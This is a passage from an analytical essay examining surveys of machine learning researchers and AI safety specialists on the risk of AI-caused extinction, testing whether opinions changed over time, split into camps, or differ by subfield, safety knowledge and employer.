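Dropouts may also explain some of the difference. About a quarter of participants in 2022 never answered this question, and if they were less worried than the rest, the 2022 mean was too high. But even if all of them would have answered zero, including them would have lowered the mean only to 10.6 percent. Dropouts can therefore account for at most 3.4 of the 5 points, and probably much less. The rest must come from changed opinions, differences between the people who took part each year, or both.

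### Asking the same people again

A panel avoids much of this problem. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had responded in 2016, using the original definition of HLMI, and 84 (24 percent) replied.

The repeated questions did include risk. The researchers asked the five-outcome question again, and 68 people answered it in both years. However, the published comparison combines the five probabilities into a single score:

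score = 2 × P(extremely good) + P(on balance good) − P(on balance bad) − 2 × P(extremely bad)

The average score was 0.48 in 2016, about halfway between neutral and "on balance good", and by 2019 it had fallen by 0.006. The margin of error is about 0.18 in either direction, so a large shift in the group's average outlook is unlikely.

The score can't show whether these people's views moved apart. If half had become more hopeful and half more fearful by the same amount, the average would not have moved. The score can also miss a change in one person's view. Someone who was certain of a neutral outcome in 2016, and by 2019 thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes equally likely, would score zero both times. Comparing those 68 pairs of answers on the "extremely bad" outcome would give the most direct evidence available on whether individual ML authors changed their minds about extinction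 in those years, but Zhang and colleagues did not publish a separate result for that outcome.

The panel is too small to settle whether established researchers became more cautious about timing while newcomers did not. For the 49 people with matching forecasts, the date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecasts from the two full samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. But the panel's change was not statistically significant, and its direction depended on the format of the question. Among the 22 people who gave probabilities, the average chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42 to 25 percent. Among the 27 who gave years, the median wait for a 50 percent chance fell from 47 to 40 years.

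LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, is a larger and more recent attempt. It started in June 2025, and its members receive new questions every month. The original expert panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Some of the experts would qualify as ML authors, but many would not, so a change in LEAP's forecasts may not reflect a change among machine learning researchers.

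In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from its first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Participants spread their probabilities over a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

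| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These are changes of mind, since the same people gave both sets of answers. Surveying the same people twice also reveals changes that cancel out in an average, which two separate samples could not show. Within nine months, 15 percent of the 264 experts and superforecasters raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one, nearly 70 people in all. Over the same period, the experts' average rose by only a fifth of a level.

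Opinions may have moved closer together, since the gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels and the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent. But the published figures don't show whether the people whose answers changed most moved away from the extremes or toward them. The question was also only about the size of AI's impact, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone could both choose level 10.

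In the ninth wave, LEAP's members gave forecasts about a global AI catastrophe. The tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered AI's possible benefits instead. If the institute repeats the catastrophe questions, it can compare each person's two answers. Even then, people who answer questions about AI every month may come to think about it differently from colleagues who never do.

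### ChatGPT and the open letters

Even if researchers did change their minds between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, comparing the results wouldn't show why. ChatGPT was released in that period, and two open letters were published, the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. Governments also began to discuss regulation seriously. The difference between the surveys combines the effects of all these events with any effect of the new venues and the higher completion rate.

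These events may have mattered even though the answers on extinction stayed steady, because effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose everyone answered 5 percent in 2022. If ChatGPT then led half of them to raise their answer to 9, and the open letters annoyed the other half into lowering theirs to 1, the mean would still be 5 percent even though the field had split. A wider spread of answers in 2023 would not prove that the letters had backfired either, because ChatGPT could have split opinion by itself, by impressing some researchers and disappointing others.

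To isolate the effect of a letter, researchers need a group that was not exposed to it but experienced everything else. They could show the letter to a random half of participants before asking about extinction, which would measure the immediate effect of reading it, but not the effect of months of argument about it. Alternatively, if a letter appears while a survey is under way, they could compare answers from the days before and after. ChatGPT would have influenced both groups about equally. They would still have to check that early and late respondents were similar, since people who need three reminders may differ from people who reply at once.

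LEAP's monthly waves make such comparisons easier, but the panel started more than two years after the 2023 letters. Researchers can now only ask its members to recall what they thought before ChatGPT, and their current beliefs might well influence their answers.

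## Have the answers split into two camps?

The Decoder covered the 2023 survey under the headline *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. AI Impacts wrote that the same answers showed "few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI". Both descriptions can be accurate. Researchers' estimates of the risk vary enormously, but that could reflect one broad spread of opinion as easily as two groups with a gap between them. Determining which is right requires the full distribution of answers, and the organizers have published only parts of it.

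### The published shares

The table shows what share of respondents gave at least a certain probability. A dash means that the organizers have not reported the figure.

| Question | Year | 5% or more | 10% or more | 25% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | 2016 | – | – | – | 3% |
| | 2022 | – | 48% | – | 9% |
| | 2023 | 58% | 38% | about 10% | – |
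| Any cause | 2023 | – | 47% | – | – |
| Loss of control | 2023 | – | 51% | – | – |
| Any cause, within 100 years | 2023 | – | 41% | – | – |

Only two pairs of figures use the same question and the same cutoff in different years: the fall from 48 to 38 percent between 2022 and 2023, and the rise from 3 to 9 percent between 2016 and 2022. In the range that Grace and colleagues give for 2023, "between 38% and 51%", only the 38 comes from the same question as the 48 percent from 2022, so the range doesn't show that little changed.

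The fall to 38 percent is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Dropouts are a better explanation, because a quarter of the 2022 participants never answered this question. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent, the 2022 share would have been 36 percent and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but a milder version could account for part of the change.

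The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least an even chance rose from 3 percent (about 11 people) in 2016 to 9 percent (about 50 people) in 2022. This rise is also about four standard errors, and it is the best sign in the series of a pessimistic camp forming.

The group seems to have shrunk again by 2023. The organizers have not reported how many people answered 50 percent or more that year, but the mean limits how many could have. Suppose 9 percent still did. Even if they all answered exactly 50, and everyone else gave the lowest answer consistent with the table (0, 5, 10 or 25), the mean would be 8.5 percent. The actual mean was 9.0, so a 9 percent share would be possible only if almost nobody had answered 1, 15, 20 or 80. The true share was therefore almost certainly lower. By the same reasoning, the most worried tenth of respondents averaged at most about 55 percent,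 so few of them can have been close to certain of disaster.

### A quarter at 1 percent or less, a quarter at 20 or more

The direct questions about extinction or disempowerment allow a better comparison of spread, though only between 2022 and 2023. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 22.1 points in 2022 and 23.0 in 2023 for the any-cause question, and 26.2 and 26.0 for the loss-of-control question. With about 150 answers to each question in 2022, chance alone could move these figures by a point or two, so there is no sign that researchers' answers became more spread out.

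The preprint also gives the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For the any-cause question, it was 19 points in both years. The 25th percentile can't be higher than the median, which was 5, and hardly anyone answers with a number like 19 or 22, so the two percentiles were almost certainly 1 and 20 percent. The range for loss of control was 29 points in both years, which suggests 1 and 30 percent. For the question with the 100-year deadline, it was 19.9 points, which suggests 0.1 and 20 percent.

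At least a quarter of respondents to the any-cause question gave 1 percent or less, and at least a quarter gave 20 percent or more. When the question set a 100-year deadline, at least a quarter gave 0.1 percent or less, so some researchers do use fractions of a percent. If the quartiles stayed the same, so did the gap between them in log-odds. But quartiles that fall on popular round numbers are as hard to shift as the median, so two identical ranges are weaker evidence of stability than they look.

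The distribution has a large mass near zero and a tail that reaches 100 percent, with clusters at round numbers. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 20 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5 percent but less than 10, and most of them presumably wrote exactly 5. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary suspected that many people write 5 percent to mean "small chance, don't know". If so, the cluster at 5 partly reflects how people express uncertainty, and the people in it may not share a view.

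### Why the published figures can't settle it

Answers can be widely spread with a long tail and still have only one peak. For example, the gamma curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the 2023 any-cause answers has a shape parameter of (16.2/23.0)², or about 0.5, so it falls steadily. Earlier, the bimodality coefficient wrongly indicated two peaks for this kind of curve.

In an invented sample of 100 researchers with a clear gap in the middle, twenty answer 0 percent, ten answer 1, twenty-three answer 5, twenty answer 10 and eight answer 20. Nobody answers between 20 and 50. Twelve answer 50, four answer 70 and three answer 90.

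| | 2023 any-cause answers | Falling curve | Sample with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1 (inferred) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Median | 5 | 7.4 | 5 |
| 75th percentile | 20 (inferred) | 21 | 20 |
| 95th percentile | 70 | 62 | 70 |
| Share answering 10% or more | 47% | 43% | 47% |
| Mean | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 | 22.9 | 23.0 |

The 95th percentile comes from Kauk's reanalysis. Both columns come close to the real figures, and the sample with a gap comes closer, but mainly because its members answer in round numbers. If people in the falling-curve sample rounded too, someone at 7.4 would write 5, and many people just below 10 would write 10.

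The published statistics are compatible with answers that become steadily less common as the risk estimate rises, and also with a separate group of about a fifth of researchers who put the risk at 50 percent or more. They rule out an even split between people near 0 and people near 100, which would have a standard deviation of almost 50 points, about twice the actual one. If the 75th percentile is 20, no more than a quarter of respondents answered above 20 percent, so any worried camp above that level is much smaller than the rest of the field.

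Questions with labeled options avoid the problem of round numbers. In 2023 the organizers summarized the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI given a badly specified goal would deliver exactly what people asked for instead of what they wanted, and asked whether it points at an important problem. AI Impacts reports that 5 percent of 1,322 respondents called it not a real problem, 9 percent not an important one, 32 percent moderately important, 41 percent very important and 13 percent among the most important in the field. The answers have a single peak, at "very important," with few people at the dismissive end.

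Another question asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research:

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely | 11% | 11% |
| To a large extent | 48% | 44% |
| Somewhat | 25% | 29% |
| Not much | 14% | 15% |
| Hardly at all | 3% | 2% |

If the field had divided into people who take the danger seriously and people who think it is a confusion, one would expect a crowd at each end. Both years show one peak instead, and the middle grew slightly. Neither question asks for a probability of extinction, though, and a researcher who is worried about AI may still think that the public worries for the wrong reasons. (Field's two clusters came from patterns across several questions, so they don't conflict with this.)

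### Optimists who see danger and pessimists who see promise

Individual answers to the five-outcome question also often spanned both good and bad outcomes. In 2023, 48 percent of the optimists (who were 68 percent of respondents) gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave the best outcome at least that much. Grace and colleagues also report that 64 percent of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and worst outcomes.

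General outlook separates the worried from the unworried poorly. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Optimists who did so made up about 33 percent of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48), which is more than half of that group. Outlook still matters a good deal, since these figures imply that about 78 percent of non-optimists gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 48 percent of optimists.

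Fewer than half of the respondents held the views we would expect in a field split between confident optimists and confident pessimists. About 35 percent of the sample were optimists who gave the worst outcome less than a 5 percent chance, and at most 13 percent were pessimists who gave the best outcome less than a 5 percent chance.

Answers did not become more extreme over time. The mean probabilities researchers gave to the best and worst outcomes added up to 36 percent in 2016, 38 percent in 2022 and 32 percent in 2023. That total should have grown if researchers had been splitting into one camp that expected the best outcome and another that expected the worst.

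Disagreements between uncertain people are also easier to misread than disagreements between certain ones. A researcher who answers 5 percent and one who answers 20 percent both expect humanity to survive. They may disagree sharply about how much effort should go into preventing extinction, but each can treat the other's figure as a reasonable guess.

This evidence has two limitations. Asking people to fill in five boxes that must add up to 100 encourages them to put something in every box, which may make them look less certain than they are. The field could also be split even if every researcher were uncertain, as it would be if half answered 5 percent and the other half 40.

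It is hard to tell from Grace and colleagues' chart whether these answers split into two camps. The chart shows 800 randomly chosen respondents as vertical bars, each divided according to that person's five probabilities, and arranges them from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic. The two ends stand out because one extreme fills most of each bar there, but sorting any varied group puts its extremes at the ends. A gap between camps would appear as a sudden step along the row, which is difficult to spot when each bar has five parts. A histogram of the probabilities for the worst outcome would be more useful, but the paper does not include one.

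### The December 2024 reanalysis

In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis, which found two clusters in the forecasts for full automation of labor. Adamczewski covers only when AI will be able to replace human workers and explicitly excludes the questions about whether AI's impact will be good or bad, so the reanalysis has no results on extinction.

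Earlier charts of the survey used a format, since corrected, that could mislead people about polarization. They showed the average forecast with a 95 percent confidence interval, which indicates how precisely the survey estimates the average. The band around the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, so a reader might conclude that researchers had come to agree. Grace and colleagues warn that it was thinner only because more people took part.

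Adamczewski instead shades the range that contains the middle half of individual forecasts. These forecasts gave AI a 1 to 60 percent chance of being able to do all human tasks or occupations by 2048, and a 25 to 100 percent chance by 2103. A band containing 95 percent of individual forecasts would cover nearly the whole chart.

Some of that width comes from the survey itself. Adamczewski pooled people asked about tasks with people asked about occupations, and the second group gave much later dates. The report concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree. Pooling makes sense because readers otherwise tend to quote only the earlier date. But it would be a serious mistake in a search for camps, since asking two random groups different questions could by itself produce two peaks.

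The clusters in the automation forecasts are the closest thing to a published finding of two camps in ESPAI. Adamczewski identified them by looking at histograms of a single year's data, without a formal test. Neither Adamczewski nor Grace and colleagues tested the extinction answers for two peaks, and nobody else appears to have published such a test, for one survey or across several.

### A test that the data would allow

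Missing data is not the main obstacle. Grace and colleagues have posted anonymized data for their paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts links to the full set of anonymized 2023 responses. For 2016, a researcher would need the numbers behind the chart of 355 answers that Grace published in 2017. Adamczewski's code and the 2023 data it uses are also public. AI Impacts plans to use the code for future surveys, but it would have to be extended to handle the extinction questions.

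The simplest step would be to count how many people gave each exact answer in each year. That would show at once whether the range between 20 and 50 percent had emptied out. A formal test could then go as follows:

1. **Keep the questions apart.** Compare the five-outcome question across 2016, 2022 and 2023, and each of the two older direct questions across 2022 and 2023. If the files record where people published, use only NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2023.
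2. **Equalize the samples.** Draw many random subsets of the same size from each year, such as 300 people for the five-outcome question, so that the larger survey doesn't look more divided merely because of its size.
3. **Simulate a field without camps.** Fit a smooth curve with one peak to each year's answers, draw artificial respondents from it, and make them round as real ones do. The other four outcomes in the five-outcome question show which numbers attract people regardless of the subject.
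4. **Compare the dips.** Calculate the dip for the real answers and for the simulated ones. A second peak is credible only if the real dip is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones, and a growing split only if that excess increases from one survey to the next.
5. **Vary the treatment of zeros.** Repeat the comparison in log-odds, replacing each zero with 0.5, 0.1 and then 0.01 percent. A split that appears with only one of these values says little about researchers.

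Even this test could miss a modest change. On the five-outcome question, the share of people answering 50 percent or more would have to change by about three percentage points between surveys to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The any-cause question would require a change of about six points, because only 149 people answered it in 2022.

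## Are views tied to subfield and knowledge of safety research?

A chart of the whole field can hide a division between groups. If AI safety researchers put the risk of extinction near 30 percent and everyone else put it near 5 percent, the chart might show no second peak because there are so few safety researchers. ESPAI's organizers ask respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, but Grace and colleagues do not report the extinction answers by area. The evidence on safety researchers comes from much smaller surveys.

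### How Field found two outlooks

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, or about 10 percent. Most of the addresses belonged to NeurIPS authors. Field added around 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the work.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To choose the statements, Field had a language model extract the main objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Field then calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of statements, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match, and drew a network linking the pairs with a correlation of at least 0.25.

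The network had two clusters, a "tool" outlook and an "agent" outlook. People with the "tool" outlook play down catastrophic risks and see AIs as goalless and easy to switch off. Those with the "agent" outlook believe that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

These links are unlikely to be due to chance. With 111 people, two unrelated answers would show a correlation of 0.25 or stronger less than 1 percent of the time. But Field clustered statements rather than people, so the network shows issue alignment but not whether people form two camps. Testing for camps would require adding up each person's answers and checking whether the totals form two peaks, which Field did not report doing.

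A correlation of 0.25 is also weak enough that many researchers could hold mixed views, since one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in the other. In Field's sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, although the first belongs to the "agent" outlook and the second to the "tool" outlook. The two answers are consistent, because a researcher can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to take it seriously.

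Some respondents do sound like members of opposing camps. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly", while another complained that people think AI "will eventually behave in a way that will destroy humans".

### Seven safety researchers

The safety researchers stood out from the academics on most of the statements.

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics |
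|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 |

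In the table, the two groups differ least on self-preservation (whether an AI would want to keep running), which is one of the two beliefs that define the "agent" outlook. They differ more on whether people could stop a badly behaved AI.

Every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, so the column seems to cover only seven people. The gap on whether risks are overstated is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. But seven people, most of whom came through one fellowship, are weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

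The size of a group divide in a sample like this also depends on whom the organizer invited. Being a safety researcher explains a little under a fifth of the variance in responses to the statement that risks are overstated. If safety researchers had made up half of the sample, with the same averages and the same disagreement within each group, it would have explained about 40 percent.

Combining safety researchers with everyone else also affects the two clusters, because adding a few people who give extreme answers to every question creates correlations between the answers. Even if answers to "risks are overstated" and "we can always turn them off" were uncorrelated within each group, combining the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.15. Field's cutoff was 0.25, so this can't fully explain the clusters, but it may explain a good part of them. Redrawing the network without the safety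 researchers would test this.

### Knowing the vocabulary

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Two of the safety terms matter most here. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of the first or had only heard of it, and 58 percent said the same of the second. (Field's abstract states that only 21 percent "had heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the detailed results, that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

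People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity explains about 5 percent of the variance in that answer.

The comparison on scalable oversight is weak evidence because only about 26 people counted as familiar with the term, and just four of them (15 percent) agreed that we can always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 is too low for even one of them to have answered 4 or 5. If all seven were among the 26, about 21 percent of the other familiar respondents agreed. That is still half the figure for unfamiliar respondents, but with so few people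 the difference could be chance.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". But people can hold an idea without knowing the specialist term for it. Just over half of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14 percent of the sample must therefore have accepted the idea while barely knowing the term "instrumental convergence". Researchers don't always know the vocabulary of their own field either. Around two in five respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization or Markov random fields, terms Field took from university machine learning courses.

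### Does learning make people worry?

ESPAI's question about how much thought people had given to smarter-than-human machines offers a much larger comparison, although it doesn't measure what they know.

| Answer (2023) | "Very little" or "a little" thought | "A lot" or "a great deal" of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 9% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome given HLMI, median | 5% | 5% |
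| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 41%* |
| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 71%* |

\*Grace and colleagues print these two figures the other way around, almost certainly by mistake. If 71 percent of those who had thought a lot had put the chance of the worst outcome above 10 percent, that group's median could not have been 5 percent.

The printed table has its figures the wrong way around, which led to a caption saying that people who had thought more were "substantially more likely" to give high probabilities to extremely negative outcomes. With the figures corrected, the difference is seven percentage points. That is nearly three standard errors, so it's probably real, but prior thought explains only about half a percent of the variation in who answered above 10 percent. People who had thought more also gave slightly more weight to the best outcome.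 The gap between medians of 5 and 9 on the direct questions looks bigger, but when people give round answers, a small shift in opinion can move the median a lot.

If people who know more about AI safety really are somewhat more worried, studying the arguments may have convinced them that the danger is serious, or they may have studied the arguments because they were already worried. Grace and colleagues raise the second possibility.

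Selection of this kind can produce a large gap even if reading changes no one's mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried. A fifth of the worried researchers read the safety literature (20 people), as do one in twenty of the others (45 people). Among the 65 readers, 31 percent are worried, compared with about 9 percent of the non-readers. A surveyor might conclude from this pattern that reading the literature makes researchers more than three times as likely to be worried, although in this example it has no effect.

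Randomly assigning what people learn would separate the two readings. Field tried a small version of this by giving each respondent one of four passages. Three, one each by Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned about dangerous technology. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI that avoided the subject of extinction, was the baseline. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They had become slightly more concerned on average, but Field could not show that the passages had made a difference.

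That result is weak evidence against the idea that learning raises concern. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for knowing a literature. Still, Field's two conclusions are in tension. If skeptics mainly lack information, a good summary of the argument should move at least some of them. But Field takes the lack of movement as a sign of "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews", in which case more information may not help much.

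A better test would follow the same researchers for several years and record their estimates before and after some of them take up safety research. If those who switched were more worried than their colleagues before switching, selection explains at least part of the gap.

### What safety specialists answer

People who work on AI safety know its literature best, and their risk estimates are much higher than those of ML authors. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked for the probability that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the probability that this will happen because AI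 systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

In February 2026, the organizers of an existential security summit for leading figures in existential risk work asked attendees for the probability that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Fifty-nine attendees let the organizers publish their answers. The table also includes the closest ESPAI question and a third survey of specialists, which a separate team ran around the same time as Bensinger's.

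| Survey | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Much worse future through too little safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Much worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers want | 30% | about 40% |
| Separate team, around 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
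| ESPAI, 2023 | 655 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The summit question does not mention AI, so its answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could end or permanently disempower humanity. One attendee put most of their probability on disasters such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Bensinger's questions are broader in a different way, because they include futures in which people are still alive and in charge but things are drastically worse than they might have been. Some of the gap between these two groups and ML authors therefore comes from the broader questions.

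The specialists also disagree a great deal among themselves, even though they know the same literature. At the summit, the middle half of answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. The standard deviation was 24.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 22.2 points among ML authors on the 100-year question. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from MIRI had a median of 70 percent on the second question, compared with 26 percent for those from OpenAI.

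Critics of the summit survey objected that its organizers had invited people partly because they already agreed. One critic described a circular process in which the organizers invite people who share a set of ideas, have them read essays by central members of that group, poll them, and then report that leading thinkers agree. The critic roughly guessed that the invitees represent about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One organizer accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but thought that many attendees had filled in the survey before reading the essays.

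The objection is right about the level of concern. The 25 percent figure doesn't represent everyone who has studied the question, because people who studied it and concluded that the risk was negligible would have had little reason to attend. But selection could also have lowered the figure. Another critic said that such a summit might poorly represent the views of some groups, including MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, and MIRI's staff gave by far the highest answers in 2021.

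### A divide, but not a trend

Despite the differences in wording, specialists and ML authors probably do differ in their views. Every summit attendee answered at least 5 percent, which was the median among ML authors, and at least a quarter of ML authors answered close to zero. People may well become safety specialists because they are already worried, in which case the divide would still be real but wouldn't be the result of what they learned from the work.

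How much of the disagreement group membership explains depends on the proportion of specialists. It would explain about 15 percent of the variance if we combined equal numbers of summit attendees and ML authors, but about 4 percent if specialists were one in twenty. In either case, most of the disagreement is between people in the same group.

The available surveys of specialists can't show whether the divide has grown, because the answer depends on which early survey is used as the baseline. Suppose the ML authors stayed at 5 percent throughout. With Bensinger's second question as the baseline, the specialists' median fell from 30 percent in 2021 to 25 percent in 2026, and the gap narrowed. With the other early survey, their median rose from 10 to 25 percent, and the gap quadrupled.

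Neither trend is reliable, because the two early surveys reached different groups and asked differently. At least 5 of Bensinger's 44 respondents worked at MIRI, compared with only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the other survey. The other survey also had respondents choose from a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Since two surveys from about the same time differed by 20 points, a difference between either of them and one from 2026 can't be attributed to a change of opinion.

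ESPAI's organizers could make a better comparison with data they already collect, by comparing the answers of respondents who work on safety with everyone else's in each round. The safety groups would be small, particularly in 2016, but the recruitment and question wording would match.

### Guessing what colleagues think

Researchers' impressions of their own field are another possible source of evidence, and people who say that the field has polarized often rely on them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested how accurate such impressions are. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. It counted only people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these 6,323 people,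 327 (about 5 percent) took part.

One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed. The figure was higher among women (46 percent) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53 percent). Some respondents objected that the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all.

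The organizers offered four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", and deliberately left out a neutral one, so everyone who took a side had to choose one half of the scale. The 36 to 64 split therefore doesn't mean that there were two camps. "Plausible" also doesn't specify a probability, so two researchers who both put the risk at 2 percent might answer differently. Agreeing didn't rule out optimism about the field, since 23 percent of respondents agreed both that such a catastrophe is plausible and that NLP will have a positive impact on the world.

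Michael and colleagues then asked respondents to predict what share of their peers would agree with each statement. The average guess was very accurate on some disputes and far off on others.

| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Language models could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
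| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| NLP should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |

Respondents expected the field to be split almost evenly on the claim about scaling, but more than four in five disagreed with it. They expected a similar split on the claim about drawing on other disciplines, but more than four in five agreed with it. People who felt completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who felt only slightly confident.

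Part of this error may come from the method. Someone with no idea what colleagues think will tend to guess near 50 percent, which makes any field look more divided than it is. Respondents also predicted the views of all 6,323 researchers, while the "actual" figures describe the 5 percent who replied. This mismatch could matter a lot for questions on which academics and company researchers disagree, because 73 percent of respondents were academics. It is a less convincing explanation for the scaling result, because the true figure would be 47 percent only if people who believed in scaling were less than a quarter as likely to take part as people who didn't. Michael and colleagues suggest that social media may amplify controversy and a few dominant voices.

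They also looked for camps in the answers themselves, much as Field later did. They found two sets of beliefs that tended to go together, one optimistic about language models and one pessimistic, but warned that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps". The strongest pattern in the data, support for or opposition to scaling, explained only 11.7 percent of the variance across all the answers and background characteristics.

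Belief in a possible catastrophe wasn't limited to researchers who were optimistic about AI's abilities. In one of the weaker patterns, it was associated with the views that much NLP research is dubious and that work on explaining AI systems is on the wrong track. The 36 percent shouldn't be treated as a single group, because some may have feared a superhuman machine and others a poorly understood one that people trust too much.

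Researchers can also underestimate how much they disagree. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much their view of when HLMI will arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10 percent said "a lot", and 44 percent said "not much". Yet individual forecasts for human-level AI are spread over many decades. Only people near the middle of such a wide range can truthfully say they don't differ much from the typical researcher, and it is hard to see how nearly half of the field could be that close to the middle.

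Specialists in AI risk can also misjudge their colleagues' views. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a drastic loss of the future's value because of unsolved technical safety problems. In the 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organizations who worked on safety or strategy (58 percent) did so on the closest question. Bensinger thought that views had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the original prediction had been too confident.

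## Are views tied to employer?

In Bensinger's 2021 survey of safety specialists, the medians for MIRI and OpenAI staff were 44 points apart. Nobody has published anything comparable for ML authors. The closest evidence compares people in industry with people in academia, and their views on extinction look almost the same.

### The same 5 percent in industry and academia

Grace and colleagues give these medians for the 2023 ESPAI, in percent:

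| Question | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI "extremely good" | 12.75 | 10 |
| HLMI "on balance good" | 30 | 25 |
| HLMI "more or less neutral" | 20 | 20 |
| HLMI "on balance bad" | 15 | 15 |
| HLMI "extremely bad" | 5 | 5 |
| Extinction or disempowerment (direct questions) | 5 | 5 |

People in industry assign slightly more probability to the two good outcomes. The medians for the worst outcome are the same.

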